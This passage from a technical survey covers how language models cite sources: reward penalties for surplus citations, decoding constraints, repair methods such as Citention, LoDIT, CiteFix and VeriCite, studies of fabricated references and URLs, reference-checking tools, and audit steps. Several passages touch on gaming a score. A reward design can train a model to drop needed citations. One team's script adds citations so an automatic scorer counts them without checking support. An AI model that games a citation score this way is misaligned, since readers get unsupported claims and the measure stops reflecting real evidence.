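With c = 0.2, the threshold is about 17%, so a model that maximizes the reward will omit a document with a 5% chance of being needed, and one in twenty such sentences will lack support. Increasing c to 1 raises the threshold to 50%. A small penalty suits a builder who cares more about complete evidence than short citation lists.

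A judge that mistakes partial support for full support makes under-citation worse, because the reward then trains the model to drop citations needed to fully support a sentence.

The surplus penalty also has to be part of a larger reward. Huang and colleagues' results show why that reward needs a term for answer correctness, and it should also penalize claims that need a citation but have none. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) strikes a similar balance for the content of answers by combining rubric coverage with the share of statements that are both necessary and correct. If only coverage is scored, an answer can score highly while containing a lot of poor material.

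Checking for surplus citations takes more computation than checking support. Support needs one entailment test per sentence. Deleting citations one at a time to find surplus adds a test for each citation, so a sentence with three citations needs four tests in total. This method may undercount the surplus, but with an accurate judge the count is zero only when the set is minimal. Zhu and colleagues sampled 71,680 reports during training. If each had 30 claims with three citations, the number of tests would rise from about 2.2 million to 8.6 million. Huang and colleagues switched to a smaller entailment model during reinforcement learning to save time, but a weaker judge is also more likely to reward the wrong citations. Testing for surplus in only a random sample of sentences would also reduce computation, but it would make the reward noisier.

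## Correcting citations when the answer is produced

Many builders can't retrain the model they use, often because they only have access through a company's API. They can still restrict the citations it writes, change its instructions, use its internal signals or check each sentence afterwards. Restricting citations adds almost no computation, while checking can multiply the number of model calls.

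### Restricting the markers

If the software supplied five documents, a citation of "[6]" is an error. Constrained decoding prevents such errors. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and after an opening bracket the software can set this probability to zero for everything except the numbers 1 to 5. *GRAFT* (2026), a system for finding scientific papers, restricts paper identifiers in this way, and looking up the permitted tokens takes negligible time compared with running the model. If an API doesn't allow constrained decoding, a short script can delete invalid markers afterwards.

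The software should also write the titles and addresses in the reference list. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model connected to a database may still corrupt the details of a reference while processing the search results.

Neither measure tests whether a document supports the sentence. A clean-up script can raise a citation score without helping the reader. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one for machine-written fact-checking articles. It replaces file names with web addresses and untangles nested citations. If an article mentions a file but never cites it, the script adds a citation so the automatic scorer will count it. The team acknowledges that the script doesn't check support.

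### Changing the instructions

A better prompt adds only a few tokens to the input. One prompt in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) requires the cited results to "fully support" everything in the sentence, and another tells the model to cite the minimal number of relevant text chunks. A builder could combine the two: "Cite the smallest set of documents that together support the whole sentence, including any that supply an intermediate fact. If no document supports the sentence, don't cite one." With the last instruction, the model no longer has to attach a citation to every sentence.

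Instructions alone may not be enough. On MuSiQue, Buchmann and Gurevych told 18 models to provide every paragraph needed to verify the answer, and all of them still cited too few. Prompting a second model to correct the citations can also make them worse. When Qian and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a few worked examples in the prompt, citation quality fell significantly. Newer models may do better, but a builder should test this step before relying on it.

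### Combining the model's signals with retrieval

A model may fail to cite a document even though its internal computations point to it. Citention, Buchmann and Gurevych's repair method, uses these computations in four steps:

1. Record the probability with which the model wrote each citation. A document it didn't cite scores 0.
2. Measure attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. A document scores highly if the answer's tokens give its text a lot of weight.
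3. Score each document with two retrieval programs, BM25, which matches words, and Dragon, which compares meanings. Both search for the question and the answer together.
4. Add up the scores, using weights fitted to training examples, and cite the k documents with the highest totals.

Attention and retrieval find different evidence. For the question about the coup in Kinshasa, attention would tend to find the report containing the date in the answer. Retrieval also uses the words of the question, which help it find the page that identifies the capital.

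Buchmann and Gurevych tested Citention on six models, using their own benchmark and two datasets of long documents. The table gives average scores over all six datasets for the four larger models.

| Model | Its own citations | With retrieval | With retrieval and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.9 | 82.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
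| Qwen3-32B | 76.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 |

The full combination improved every model's average by at least 5% in relative terms. Retrieval alone provided most of the gain, which is useful because closed models don't provide access to their attention weights. Even with an open model, fast software usually doesn't expose them, so the builder has to run the finished answer through the model again. The weights also need training examples with known evidence.

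Citention doesn't determine how many documents to cite. On CiteControl, the number it returned, k, was one more than the number of documents in the known evidence, so for Maugham's age it would return three documents when two are enough. The extra document has little effect on the scores, so part of the gain may come from always returning k documents when the model alone would have cited fewer. Citention is therefore best for finding missing evidence, and it needs a further step to remove unnecessary citations.

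Strengthening the components that trigger citations is less selective. Across the full set of questions van Dort and Heuss used, it produced more warranted citations but also slightly more unwarranted ones.

### Reading the scores of document labels

Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, choose citations while the model writes, without having it write any markers. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Their method, LoDIT, works as follows:

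1. Put a label such as "AA" or "BB" before and after each document.
2. Let the model write its answer. At every token, record the logit of each label, even though the model writes an ordinary word.
3. Count the tokens in the sentence for which a document's label has a logit above 3.
4. Cite the document if that count exceeds 75% of the sentence's tokens.

The threshold of 3 works because the team fine-tuned the model to give a logit of 4 to the labels of supporting documents and 2 to the labels of other supplied documents. Without this training, the overall score fell by 22% to 47%. LoDIT is therefore an option only for builders who can fine-tune an open model.

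The team tested Llama-3.1-8B on Trust-Score, the average of answer, refusal and citation quality. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on Trust-Align's data.

| Dataset | Trust-Score: Trust-Align | Trust-Score: LoDIT | Citation F1: Trust-Align | Citation F1: LoDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 67.8 | 70.9 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| QAMPARI | 43.5 | 47.6 | 51.1 | 41.9 |
| ELI5 | 44.2 | 48.9 | 39.9 | 53.3 |

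LoDIT had the higher Trust-Score on all three datasets, but its citations were better only on ELI5. It was also trained on two additional datasets, which may explain some of the difference. Its clearest advantage is speed, as it took about 0.40 seconds per ASQA question, compared with 0.77 for a version that ran the model both with and without the documents.

Albarede and colleagues argue that the logits show which documents caused each part of the answer. This is doubtful because the training labels mark documents that support a sentence, whether or not the model used them. A better test would be to change the facts in the documents, as Abbas and colleagues did.

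### Checking each statement afterwards

The check that needs the least computation moves citations to better-matching documents. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) found that about 80% of the unverifiable facts in one model's answers were supported by a retrieved document that the model hadn't cited. Across four models, the share ranged from 67% to 91%, so most of the unverifiable facts needed a different citation rather than deletion.

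CiteFix splits the answer at its citations and ranks the retrieved documents for each piece. The best simple ranking score was 0.8 times the document's word overlap with the piece plus 0.2 times its relevance to the question. On 50 questions checked by people, this score raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% in relative terms and usually took no more than 0.015 seconds per fact. Asking a language model to choose the document raised the share by only 7% and took up to about 1.6 seconds. The test was small, but it gives no reason to try the language model first.

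CiteFix keeps the original number of citations, so it can't fix over-citation. If the model cited three documents for Maugham's age, the corrected sentence will also cite three.

Generate-then-Refine, which Qian and colleagues published in 2024, can change the number of citations. The original model writes an answer, and a separate Mistral-7B model, called the refiner, reads the question, the documents and one statement at a time. The refiner returns only the numbers of the documents that the statement should cite. Software then replaces the old citation markers and leaves the text unchanged. The builder has to fine-tune the refiner but not the model that writes the answers.

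The team first tried to train the refiner by randomly adding and deleting citations in existing answers, but this failed because the original citations weren't good enough to serve as correct examples. They then used an entailment model to test every combination of documents for each statement. They don't explain which combination they chose when several passed, so a builder who wants minimal citations should train on the minimal combinations.

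The refiner improved citation F1 for all the models tested, on all three datasets. Most of the gain was in precision. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's precision on ASQA rose from 49.6 to 74.2 and its recall from 63.6 to 68.3. The same model, prompted rather than fine-tuned, started with better citations and gained much less. Its precision rose from 64.8 to 68.1, while its recall fell from 67.4 to 65.4. The refined citations also scored better with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, so the gains weren't merely a product of the entailment model used in training. Refinement adds one call to the small model per statement, with very little text to generate.

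### VeriCite

*VeriCite* checks the evidence before the model writes its final answer. It has three stages:

1. The model writes a cited answer from all the passages. The entailment model TRUE tests each statement against its cited passages together, and the software discards the unsupported ones.
2. The model considers each passage separately and decides whether it helps to answer the question. If so, it writes an answer from that passage alone. TRUE checks the statements again, and the software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
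3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer, removes repetition and merges their citations.

With five passages, this takes up to 12 model calls instead of a single call: one for the first answer, five to assess the passages, up to five to answer from them, and one to combine the results. This count excludes the entailment tests.

The team tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on ASQA, ELI5, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Average citation F1 was 6 to 12 points higher than with ordinary prompting, and average correctness changed by less than a point. But on ELI5, correctness fell for every model, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Even after the improvement, citation F1 on MuSiQue was only 21 to 39.

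A builder may not need all three stages. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on ASQA:

| Version | Model calls | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 1 | 38.4 | 69.5 |
| Without the second stage | 2 | 38.6 | 75.4 |
| All stages, without entailment tests | Up to 12 | 41.6 | 68.9 |
| All stages | Up to 12 | 41.6 | 77.7 |

The entailment tests account for the improvement in citations, and the second stage mainly finds more of the answer. A builder who cares only about citations can get most of the benefit with two calls. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because ALCE's citation scores also rely on TRUE. But in a smaller test, checking the statements with DeepSeek-R1 instead gave almost the same citation F1 (79.2, against 80.1 with TRUE).

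VeriCite also has two gaps. Its first stage tests only whether the cited passages are sufficient, so "[1][2][3]" passes even when "[1][2]" would be enough. And it doesn't check the final answer, where the model may have introduced an error while combining the statements.

### Repairing "[1][2][3]"

A builder can add the missing step by running the deletion procedure on each sentence of the finished answer. Suppose one sentence is "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence [1][2][3]." The software tests whether the cited documents together support the sentence, then tries removing each one, starting with the lowest-ranked.

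| Documents tested | Do they support the sentence? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Keep the sentence |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Delete "[3]" |
| 1 | No | Keep "[2]" |
| 2 | No | Keep "[1]" |

The result is "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence [1][2]." The repair took four entailment tests and didn't change the wording.

The same procedure can add a missing citation. If the draft cites "[1][3]", the first test fails, so the software tests all five retrieved documents together. They support the sentence, and trying to remove each document in turn, from 5 down to 1, again leaves "[1][2]". This takes seven tests, including the first.

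Because judges such as TRUE often flag relevant citations as irrelevant, a second judge should confirm that the shortened list supports the sentence. If this check fails, the software can restore the original citations.

### What repair cannot do

Changing the citations can't fix a sentence that the documents don't support, such as "Maugham was 44 [1][2]". Searching for more evidence can make matters worse. If the draft gives his age as 46, a search for that claim might find document 6, which contains the same error. The false sentence would then pass the entailment test and gain a supporting citation. Searching with the original question is safer because it is more likely to also return the documents that give the correct age.

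A citation added after the answer is written can't show where the answer came from, because the model may not have used the cited document. A system that needs a record of where its answers came from should save which documents the model received and label citations added later.

### When to delete or rewrite the sentence

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of handling unsupported claims: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. They split 916 answers that a detector had flagged into 7,926 claims, had a model check each claim against the source, and applied the repairs to those that failed. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the software used a simpler repair or deleted the claim. The last column shows how many answers still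 contained unsupported content, according to Llama-3.1-70B.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content but also lost the most text. Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order, though they disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were more useful.

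Rewriting works well when only part of a claim is wrong. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim lost both facts, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement can go badly wrong, as in another answer where it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a complaint about its menu.

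The larger danger is editing correct sentences. Of the claims that the checker flagged and Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare with human annotations, annotators had marked only 40% as unsupported. The system edited 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found no errors. The checker's most lenient setting only raised the 40% to 46%, and it missed more real errors. The team couldn't determine how many of the disputed edits removed errors that the annotators had overlooked.

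A system should therefore look for better citations before it changes the text. If no combination of the retrieved documents supports the sentence, the right repair depends on what is wrong:

- **The documents contain the correct fact.** Rewrite "Maugham was 44" as "Maugham was 45", cite "[1][2]" and test the new sentence.
- **Only part of the sentence is supported.** In "Maugham was 45 and living in Paris", cut the part about Paris if no document mentions it.
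- **The sentence is an unsupported aside.** Delete "He wrote it in six weeks", because the answer is complete without it.
- **The sentence is the answer itself.** Search again. If the new documents don't support it either, tell the reader that the sources don't establish Maugham's age.

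## Finding fabricated references

Entailment tests and citation repairs work only if the cited document exists. If an answer cites *Maugham at Forty-Five*, the invented 1931 biography, for Maugham's age, the judge has no text to test, and a reader may search several library catalogues before giving up. A system therefore has to check first that the reference is to a real work.

### How a model invents a reference

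A model without search writes a reference as it writes any other text, one likely token at a time. If a paper's title, authors and journal appeared together many times in the training data, the model can often reproduce them. If the paper is obscure, the model may combine a real author, a plausible title and a suitable journal into a reference to a paper that does not exist.

Search prevents fabricated references only if the model copies what it finds. A model may find the right article but fill in the co-authors or page numbers from memory, or change the title. It may also produce a web address that follows a site's usual pattern but leads to no page.

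| Cause | Example | What retrieval does |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | A biography that nobody wrote | Removes nearly all such errors if the model can cite only retrieved documents |
| Search result completed from memory | The right article with invented co-authors | Leaves the error unless software copies the record |
| Altered details of a real work | A reworded title or a wrong year | Leaves the error if the model rewrites the details |
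| Invented web address | A library's real domain, followed by a page that never existed | Leaves the error if the model writes the address |

Retrieval helps most when the model only has to choose from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten papers from the records supplied with each prompt. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's citations pointed outside the list, and the researchers removed all of those citations.

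### Models without search

Models that work from memory invent references at the highest rates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) examined 69,557 references supplied by ten commercial models in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share counted as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those rates depend heavily on the matching rule. Software compared each reference with records in three scholarly databases and gave it up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Any reference scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated. If a model names a real paper with the right authors and year but leaves out a subtitle that makes up four of the title's ten words, the reference scores 0.6 × 60 + 20 + 20 = 76 and counts as hallucinated.

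About 58% of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 references in that range and judged 71 real. If the whole range counts as real, the hallucination rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from 42% to 17%. These lower figures are better estimates of how often the models cited works that don't exist, because the higher ones include many real works with incomplete or inaccurate details.

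All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent papers instead of foundational ones, probably because recent papers appear less often in training data. None of the models gave any formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for them. The simplest way to prevent fabricated references is therefore to avoid requesting references from a model that can't search.

Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the team couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

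The test may be harder than an ordinary request because in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. Models could decline to name one, but only two often did. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all its responses. When it named a paper, the rate was 21.3%.

Models can also name a real paper but describe it incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real title with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Models that got the authors wrong typically kept the real first author and invented the others, so a checker that compares only the first author would miss these errors.

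### Models with search

Models with search get most reference details right, but one wrong detail makes the whole entry wrong. In April 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each with its own search tools. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a standard text format for reference details.

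Of the details they could check, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. The rest were partly right or came from another paper or version. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct throughout, and accuracy depended on how well known the paper was:

| Papers | Correct details | Fully correct entries, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Seldom cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
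| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search. The drop in accuracy for recent papers is consistent with that, since the models searched for more than 97% of them. But new papers are harder to find and often have incomplete records, so poor search results could also explain the drop. Gemini still got 83.4% of the details of recent papers right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude, so better search or copying can close much of the gap.

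These results can't be compared with the rates for models without search. Every paper in the test existed and the prompt contained its title, so the models had little opportunity to invent a whole work.

Invented web addresses are the clearest case of fabrication that survives search. In another April 2026 paper, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the researchers tested whether each address led to a page. If it didn't, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed and the link has died. If there was no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated. These are some of the results on the research tasks from DeepResearch Bench:

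| System | Addresses | Dead, with an archived copy | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 0.0% | 5.4% |

The two research agents had a combined 10.7% of addresses that were dead with no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average search model, so the combined rate doesn't show that research agents in general invent more addresses.

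None of GPT-4.1's dead addresses had an archived copy. A system that copies addresses from a search index should sometimes return pages that have since disappeared, so GPT-4.1 may have been composing addresses instead of copying them. With only 336 addresses, this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors who use these models pass some of the errors on. In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that papers in four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. Their method estimates a total without deciding which individual references are invented:

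1. Extract the title of each reference and search for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large scholarly databases. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. Use a language model to set aside references to non-academic sources, such as news pages, and to clean up badly extracted titles. Searching again left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Look up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. Compare the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and count only the excess as invented.

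Suppose that 1.0% of references failed to match before 2023 and that 1.4% fail in a later month. If papers that month contain a million references, the estimate is 1,000,000 × (0.014 − 0.010) = 4,000 invented references. Here are the actual estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
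| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers, mainly social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in August, so the annual total assumes that the trends continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August number, and Zhao and colleagues examined only a 10% sample of its papers. The method also assumes that ordinary matching failures would have stayed at their earlier level. If newer papers cite more sources that the databases don't cover, the estimate is too high. But it may be too low, because a title counted as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and authors can copy an invented reference from one another.

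An audit in *The Lancet*, also from May 2026, found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, gives a rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for PubMed Central works out at about 1,400 per 10,000 papers.

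Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, so its audit would miss an invented reference that had neither. It counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier led to different details and the title was missing from the major databases. Practical Neurology notes that the team measured how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true biomedical rate probably lies between the two.

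Smaller audits with manual checks confirm the increase. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examined four computing conferences and found no nonexistent titles in the 2021 papers, but 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. Some were rewordings of real titles, and others matched no work at all. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and Barbre, 2026) found three hallucinated references at a large computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

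None of these audits can prove that a language model invented a particular reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) notes that authors may also copy errors from secondary sources. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use, which makes language models the most likely main cause.

Peer review catches few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers have only a few invented references among many real ones, so a reviewer who checks a small sample will probably miss them. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

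### A procedure for checking references

A builder can check references automatically and leave only the doubtful ones to a person:

1. Open the identifier or web address. If it has a DOI, retrieve the record that the publisher registered for it.
2. Compare the title, authors and year with that record. If the reference has no identifier, search a scholarly database for the title and compare the closest match.
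3. If the details disagree or the database has no match, search a second index. Choose one that covers the right kind of work, such as a library catalogue for a biography of Maugham.
4. Send whatever remains unresolved to a person, along with the closest match and the differences.

A working identifier is weak evidence that a reference is real, because it may belong to another work. Topaz and colleagues found that a model had given the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Many real references also have no DOI. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 real and faulty BibTeX entries, and checking DOIs alone caught only 21.8% of the faulty entries in the main test set.

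The comparison in step 2 needs a separate score for each detail, to help distinguish an invented work from a real one that only needs its year corrected. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a small language model to split a reference into title, authors, venue and year. The tool then finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar and scores how well each detail agrees. The language models that Kim and colleagues tested had the most trouble with authors swapped in from another paper and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

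Checking a second index prevents many false alarms. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to three databases, and it tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them had no match. It caught 96.7% of the faulty entries but also flagged 47.8% of the real ones. Each database misses many real papers, so a checker should search another one before flagging a reference.

A person checks the flagged references by looking for each work at its cited location. Bienz and colleagues' software left about five to ten references per paper for this manual step. They compared each one with its closest match to rule out typing errors, then searched the web. If the search didn't find the work, they looked at the cited pages in the cited volume. They also checked earlier versions of preprints, because titles and authors can change between versions.

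One of their cases shows why finding a title online isn't always enough to verify a reference. The reference matched no article at the cited location, but somebody had uploaded a paper with that exact title to ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. The upload had empty figures, used bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and was dated the day the conference paper that cited it was due for submission. Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as references in other papers. A checker should accept an entry only if it leads to the work itself or to a publisher's or library's record of it.

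### How many flags are right

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when invented references are rare. If 1% of 10,000 references are invented, a tool that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones will flag 95 invented references and 198 real ones.

- Of the 100 invented references, the tool flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 real references, it flags 198.

Only 95 of its 293 flags, or about a third, are right. In general, if p is the share of references that are invented, d the share of those that the tool catches, and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

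share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The tool is still useful because a person has to check 293 references instead of 10,000. But a system that deleted every flagged reference would remove about two real ones for each invented one.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the references are invented, which varies by source. If 35% are invented, as in the responses that Topaz and colleagues collected from the 2026 models without search, 96% of the same tool's flags would be correct. At the 0.27% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, only about 11% would be. A builder therefore can't judge a checker from its vendor's test set without knowing what share of the references in that set are invented.

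Current tools raise far more false alarms than the one in this example. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 real and 33 problematic. The last column applies the formula to each tool's measured rates.

| Tool | Problematic references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags right if 1% are problematic |
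|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) | 1.9% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) | 2.2% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) | 1.0% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) | 1.9% |

On this test, HalRef did no better than chance, flagging real references as often as problematic ones. The other tools did better, but at realistic rates of problematic references, a person would have to check about 50 flags to find one real problem. The test was small, and 26 of its 33 problematic references came from one document. Some false alarms arose because the tools misread references in PDF files. Software that already stores the title, authors and year separately would avoid those.

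The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as an error. Badalova and Mayr counted nonexistent works, wrong authors and incorrect DOIs as problems. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations, a different checker ranked first.

Asking a language model without search whether a reference is real can't replace looking it up. In the main test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.6% of the faulty entries but also 16.1% of the real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many faulty entries but flagged 70.2% of the real ones. Some models also flag real papers more often if they were published after the model's training. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main set, which date mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025.

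The best results came from a two-stage checker. Ordinary software first sorted the references into verified, hallucinated and uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then examined only the uncertain ones, with up to five tool calls for each. When references that remained uncertain were counted as hallucinated, the system caught 99.0% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues call this result an upper limit because they developed the first-stage software alongside the benchmark. Even at these rates, only about one flag in five would be correct if 1% of references were fabricated.

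Invented details tend to change between runs, so repeating a prompt is an easier first screen for references that a model gives from memory. When Naser ran the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the references that a model gave at least twice matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Repetition can help decide which references to check first, but it can't show that any of them is real.

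### Dead links and missing entries

A lookup can fail even when the reference is real, because the web page has moved, the site blocks automated visitors, or the database never listed the work. A checker that treats every failed lookup as a fabrication will wrongly flag careful authors' references and delete good evidence.

For web addresses, the response from the server helps to tell these cases apart. The tool urlhealth, released with *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, sorts addresses as follows:

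| Response | Archived copy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads | Not needed | Live |
| "Not found" | Yes | Dead link |
| "Not found" | No | Probably invented |
| Anything else, such as a timeout or a blocked request | Not checked | Unknown |

If a dead link has an archived copy, the citation can point to the copy instead. Links in the "unknown" group need to be checked by a person or in a real browser. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in an automated browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

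"Probably invented" is a fair label because the Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page. A real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated, even though *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes its rates as conservative. A fabricated address can also appear to work, since some sites return an ordinary page for any address under their domain. The checker should therefore compare the page's title with the title in the reference.

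Database coverage varies by field and publication date. Rao and Callison-Burch looked up papers through a service that draws on several databases, and 18.2% of the lookups in AI found nothing, compared with 2.8% in quantum computing. They attribute this to workshop papers and preprints without DOIs or database entries. Recent papers were missing more often than older ones. A builder can use such figures to decide when a failed search suggests that a reference is fabricated. If an index covers nearly every article in a field, a missing article is suspicious, but a local history pamphlet missing from the same index is no evidence of fabrication.

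### Correcting what the check finds

If the work exists but the details are wrong, software should replace the model's version with the database record. Rao and Callison-Burch tested clibib, a tool that retrieves such records. When the software looked up each paper and gave the model the record to correct its entry, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the details that had been right became wrong, compared with 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call the tool and write the entry in one process.

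Both results probably overstate how well the tool works. The researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key. In the separate correction step, the software started from the paper's known address or DOI, while the models in the combined process had to find it themselves. A deployed system would have to identify the right paper first. The general approach is still sound, because a program that copies a record can't invent a co-author.

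Models can correct their own web addresses if they get the result of a check. When models could check addresses with the urlhealth tool while answering, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, in a separate breakdown of the final answers, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were still labelled as probably invented. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, so 7.5% of its final addresses were dead. It would be safer for software to block failed addresses than to rely on the model to drop them.

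If a cited work doesn't exist, the system shouldn't replace it with the real paper that has the most similar title, because that paper may not address the claim. It should instead treat the claim like any other unsupported sentence. Topaz and colleagues checked only whether references were real and accurate, not whether they supported the passage, and the checkers that Kim and colleagues tested have the same limit. Goyal's medical model, trained with a reward for real references, cited well-known papers on the wrong subject. An existence check also can't detect when an answer misreports a real page.

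Corrections become much harder after publication. Maxim Topaz told 林 that publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. The *Lancet* team recommends automatic checks at submission and screening of published papers. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* went further and wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving Richardson's work.

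## Auditing a deployed search assistant

Researchers tested most of these training and repair methods on benchmarks with fixed documents. A deployed search assistant searches the live web, where pages change or disappear, and its provider may replace the model or the search engine without notice. An audit measures the citations that users get.

### The steps of an audit

1. Choose questions that resemble real use, from the product's own logs if possible, with enough from each subject to report it separately.
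2. Collect the answers within a short period, using a neutral prompt that doesn't mention citations. Ask each question more than once.
3. Save every cited page immediately, before it changes.
4. Pair each statement with the page or pages it cites.
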